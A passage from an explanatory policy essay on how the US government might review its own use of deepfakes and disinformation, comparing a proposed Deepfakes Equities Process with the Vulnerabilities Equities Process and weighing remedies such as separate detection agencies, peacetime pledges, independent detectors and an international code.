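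The House passed its defense bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The Senate's version would require a report on emerging technology and cognitive warfare, according to Bill Sponsor, a site that tracks legislation. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of a separate spending bill, cites the defense bill by its Senate number, which suggests it had not become law when the committee wrote the summary.

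Pentagon AI policy has changed mainly by making the technology easier to get. *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) reports that in December 2025 Hegseth announced GenAI.mil, a platform based on Google's Gemini that was available to all military personnel at once. The memo mentions using it to write documents and conduct research. If the platform's rules allow it, an influence unit could presumably also draft posts with it without a purchase request. The responsible-AI framework that SOCOM's spokesman cited requires human oversight, but a human can still approve a false message.

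### How the government reviews secret software flaws

When a government agency discovers a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about, it can use the flaw to break into an adversary's computers or tell the maker, who can then fix it for everyone. Since millions of Americans may use the same software, keeping the secret leaves them exposed too. The United States decides such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017. "Equities" here means the interests that different agencies have in the outcome. The main steps are:

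1. An agency that obtains an unknown flaw submits it, with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret.
2. A secretariat at the National Security Agency (NSA) alerts the other agencies.
3. Agencies with a stake in the flaw agree or object within a few days.
4. If they disagree, their experts confer, and a board from several agencies decides.
5. The government either tells the maker or keeps the flaw for its own use and reconsiders the decision later.

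Subrahmanian told Lostri and colleagues that a security flaw in a popular browser, or in a router used across American networks, is a strong candidate for disclosure. The board can also let an agency exploit a flaw for a limited time before disclosing it. The NSA has a double role in this process, since it runs the secretariat and also uses flaws to spy.

### The proposed review for deepfakes

Byman and colleagues proposed a Deepfakes Equities Process in 2023. In the fuller 2024 version, a senior National Security Council official would chair a commission with one representative each from the Pentagon, the State, Justice and Treasury departments, and the national intelligence director's office. An agency that wanted to use a deepfake would explain its plan and the likely damage if someone exposed it. The commission would start from a presumption against deepfakes, and the president would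 have to approve any exception. During a war, the president could delegate that power, for example to the defense secretary.

The commission might also include someone from civil society with a security clearance, to speak for the public. In an example from Byman and colleagues, an agency wants to discredit a dictator with a deepfake that shows him persecuting a minority. Members of that minority in the United States would fear for their relatives and might lobby Congress because of an American forgery. A voting-rights group might foresee this sooner than an intelligence agency would. But a cleared representative couldn't tell the public what the commission had approved.

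The comparison with software flaws is imperfect. A software flaw exists whatever the government decides, and someone else may find it, so keeping it secret creates risk from the first day. A deepfake does no harm until somebody makes and releases it, which justifies an even stronger presumption against deepfakes. The software process can also end with a disclosure that makes people safer, but the deepfake proposal has no equivalent, such as a deadline for admitting to old fakes.

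A bigger weakness is that the commission would review only deepfakes. Reuters reported no deepfakes in the campaign against Chinese vaccines, the most damaging US operation on record, so the commission might never have reviewed it. Lostri raised the general point, and Byman agreed that a similar process could cover all deliberate disinformation. He and his co-authors focused on deepfakes because the technology is new and could do unusual harm to Americans' faith in their government.

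Lostri also asked whether the commission would decide what to do about deepfakes that the government finds in circulation. Byman said it would discuss them but would concentrate on proposed American deepfakes. Nobody would therefore be specifically responsible for deciding whether to publish a detector's result on a deepfake from an ally or a US command, which is the decision that matters most for even-handedness.

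Speed is another difficulty, because officials are most likely to want a deepfake in a crisis. Byman expected the first cases to take weeks or months and later ones to go faster, as officials compared each proposal with earlier ones. His model was the targeted killing of terrorist leaders, which the highest officials first handled themselves and which later became a bureaucratic routine. That precedent is only partly reassuring, because a routine saves time partly because officials stop reconsidering whether to use the tactic at all. The House proposal on colonels would also move approval down the ranks, while the commission would require it to come from the president.

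### A disloyal general on video

Byman and colleagues suggest a case in which a deepfake might be defensible. An autocrat (Vladimir Putin in their version) is about to invade a neighbor. An intelligence agency makes a deepfake of one of his generals voicing disloyalty and plants it where only the autocrat and his closest aides will see it. The agency hopes he will distrust his army and call off the attack. The table applies their seven questions to this plan.

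| Question | Likely answer | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Will it work, and could something honest work instead? | Perhaps | How one man reacts |
| Who will see it? | A handful of people | Whether they keep it to themselves |
| Whom could it harm? | The general, and perhaps many others | How far a purge or war spreads |
| Is it legal? | Disputed before a war | Whether deception counts as coercion |
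| Whom does it depict? | A living general, not a head of state | Little guesswork |
| What is it for? | Preventing an invasion | Whether the attack is really imminent |
| Can anyone trace it? | Probably not at first | How long the secret lasts |

The chance of success is mostly a guess. Byman and colleagues warn that the leader might attack sooner or purge his officers. Suppose there is a 40% chance that he believes the video and, if he does, a 30% chance that he postpones the invasion and a 20% chance that he does something worse. The plan then has a 12% chance of helping and an 8% chance of making matters worse. If the 30% and the 20% are swapped, the plan does more harm than good, assuming the good and bad outcomes are about equally large. No analyst can reliably tell a 20% chance from a 30% chance when predicting how a leader will react to a video.

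The general would probably suffer most. He could go to prison or be executed for something he never said, and denying it wouldn't help him much, because a real plotter would deny it too. Byman and colleagues word their question about harm in terms of innocent civilians, so a commission that read it literally could leave out the harm to him.

The plan's legality depends on how coercion is defined. Outside war, international law forbids a state to interfere coercively in matters that another state may decide freely, such as its foreign policy. Byman and colleagues quote two accounts of coercion. Under the first, interference must be "forcible or dictatorial, or otherwise coercive" and in effect take control of the matter away from the state. A planted video probably doesn't go that far, because the autocrat still makes the decision. Under the second, coercion means trying to make a state take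 a decision it otherwise wouldn't, which is what the agency wants to do. A defender of the plan could reply that no state is free to invade its neighbor. The defender might also call the video a countermeasure, a normally unlawful act that answers an earlier wrong, but experts disagree on whether a state may take countermeasures on another state's behalf. If the planting state were already at war with the autocrat, the legal problem would mostly disappear, because planting false intelligence is a standard ruse.

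Most of the leaders whom Byman and colleagues interviewed accepted using deepfakes against an immediate threat, though one American military leader would use them only if nothing else could defeat it. Governments can instead publish honest intelligence, as the United States did about Russia's plans before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The warnings didn't stop the invasion, and they helped only to the extent that other governments believed them. If a newspaper later reported that the United States had faked evidence that a general was disloyal, its next warning would be easier to dismiss.

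The likelihood of such a report depends on another guess, the yearly chance of exposure. At 2% a year, the secret has an 18% chance of coming out within ten years. At 10% a year, the chance is 65%. The autocrat could also recognize the fake at once, blame the neighbor he was planning to invade and use the video as his excuse.

Two honest officials could answer all seven questions and still disagree, because the questions have no weights or cutoffs. The agency proposing the plan would also supply most of the estimates, and it has a reason to be optimistic. The questions are still useful because the agency has to write down its guesses to answer them, and other departments can then challenge those guesses before anyone releases the video.

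### Remedies

Making deepfakes could damage a government's defenses against them. A review is one of several ways to limit that damage, and each would repair a different part of the defenses' credibility.

| Remedy | What it could repair | Who could verify it | In use for deepfakes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret review | Public belief, by preventing scandals | Members of Congress and inspectors general with access | None known |
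| Separate agencies | Even-handedness | Congress and the public, in part | Partly |
| Peacetime pledge | Public belief | Platforms, researchers and reporters, who can find only violations | None known |
| Independent detectors | Tool quality and even-handedness | Anyone who can rerun the tests | Partly |
| International code | Public belief, especially abroad | No obvious body | None known |

#### Secret review

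The main objection to a secret review is that the public has to trust it without being able to check it. Outsiders couldn't distinguish a commission that rejected nineteen out of twenty proposals from one that approved them all. Byman and colleagues want the government to publish the procedure even if each case stays classified. The government could also publish how many proposals the commission received and approved each year. Adversaries would learn little from those numbers, but outsiders still couldn't tell whether commands were submitting all their deepfakes for review.

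#### Separate agencies

Separating the teams that detect deepfakes from those that make them would help analysts identify American fakes without offending their own boss. Outsiders can partly verify this separation because budgets and reporting lines are often public, but they can't see a private request to keep quiet. Critics usually object that the two sides need each other's expertise, but relying on it can be dangerous. NIST relied on the NSA for the random-number standard even though they belonged to different departments.

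The United States has only partly separated defensive from offensive work. DARPA and SOCOM are separate organizations but answer to the same secretary. In cybersecurity, one officer leads both Cyber Command and the NSA, which spies and also protects government secrets. President Trump kept that arrangement in December 2025, when he nominated Lieutenant General Joshua Rudd to lead both, The Record reported.

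#### A peacetime pledge

A public promise not to use deepfakes in peacetime would address the suspicion most directly. Tramazzo recommends something close to this, that the military tell the truth outside armed conflict. Byman and colleagues interviewed a technology executive who preferred "no first use", which would let a government answer a rival's deepfakes with many of its own. That policy would do little for trust, because viewers could not judge whether a new fake broke the promise without knowing which side used deepfakes first.

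Nobody can prove that a government is keeping its pledge, although reporters can show that it has broken one. A single exposed fake would do more damage after a pledge than before. A pledge would also need careful wording. Tramazzo cites as a model General Laura Richardson's vow to tell the truth in Latin America, where she led US Southern Command. A special operations command there reportedly later ran a site called La Tilde. Whether the site broke such a vow depends on whether the vow covers slant and a half-hidden sponsor or only fabricated events. The closest thing to a precedent is the CIA's promise not to use vaccination programs as cover, which was clearer because it named a specific practice.

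#### Independent control of detectors

If a university or a foreign laboratory can run the same file through its own detector, the public doesn't have to trust the government's verdict. Independent testing could also show whether the government's tools work, which the other remedies can't. For the checks to be even-handed, the independent body would have to choose which files to examine and publish every result, because a ministry that chose the files could leave out its own deepfakes.

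The best argument against this remedy is that forgers can practice against open detectors. An independent laboratory would also lack the secret intelligence that sometimes shows who made a fake. Journalists can already send files to Northwestern's service, and DARPA has handed its detection contests to a nonprofit, but neither arrangement gives outsiders control over what federal agencies announce or withhold.

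#### An international code

In their 2023 brief, Byman and colleagues suggested an international agreement on government deepfakes, perhaps through the United Nations. They cited the 2001 Budapest Convention on cybercrime, under which countries share information for investigations, as a flawed precedent. The convention is a weak precedent for a deepfake code because it helps governments catch criminals, which they usually want to do, while a deepfake code would restrict their own secret services.

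Enforcement would be the main obstacle. Investigators often can't prove who made a fake, so a state could sign the code and keep violating it. Byman and colleagues expect states that already use deepfakes to be unenthusiastic about a code, but think even they might accept limits on fakes that could disrupt industry or health care. Such a narrow ban is more realistic than a general one. If one had existed and covered all forms of deception, not just deepfakes, it might have applied to the US campaign against Chinese vaccines.
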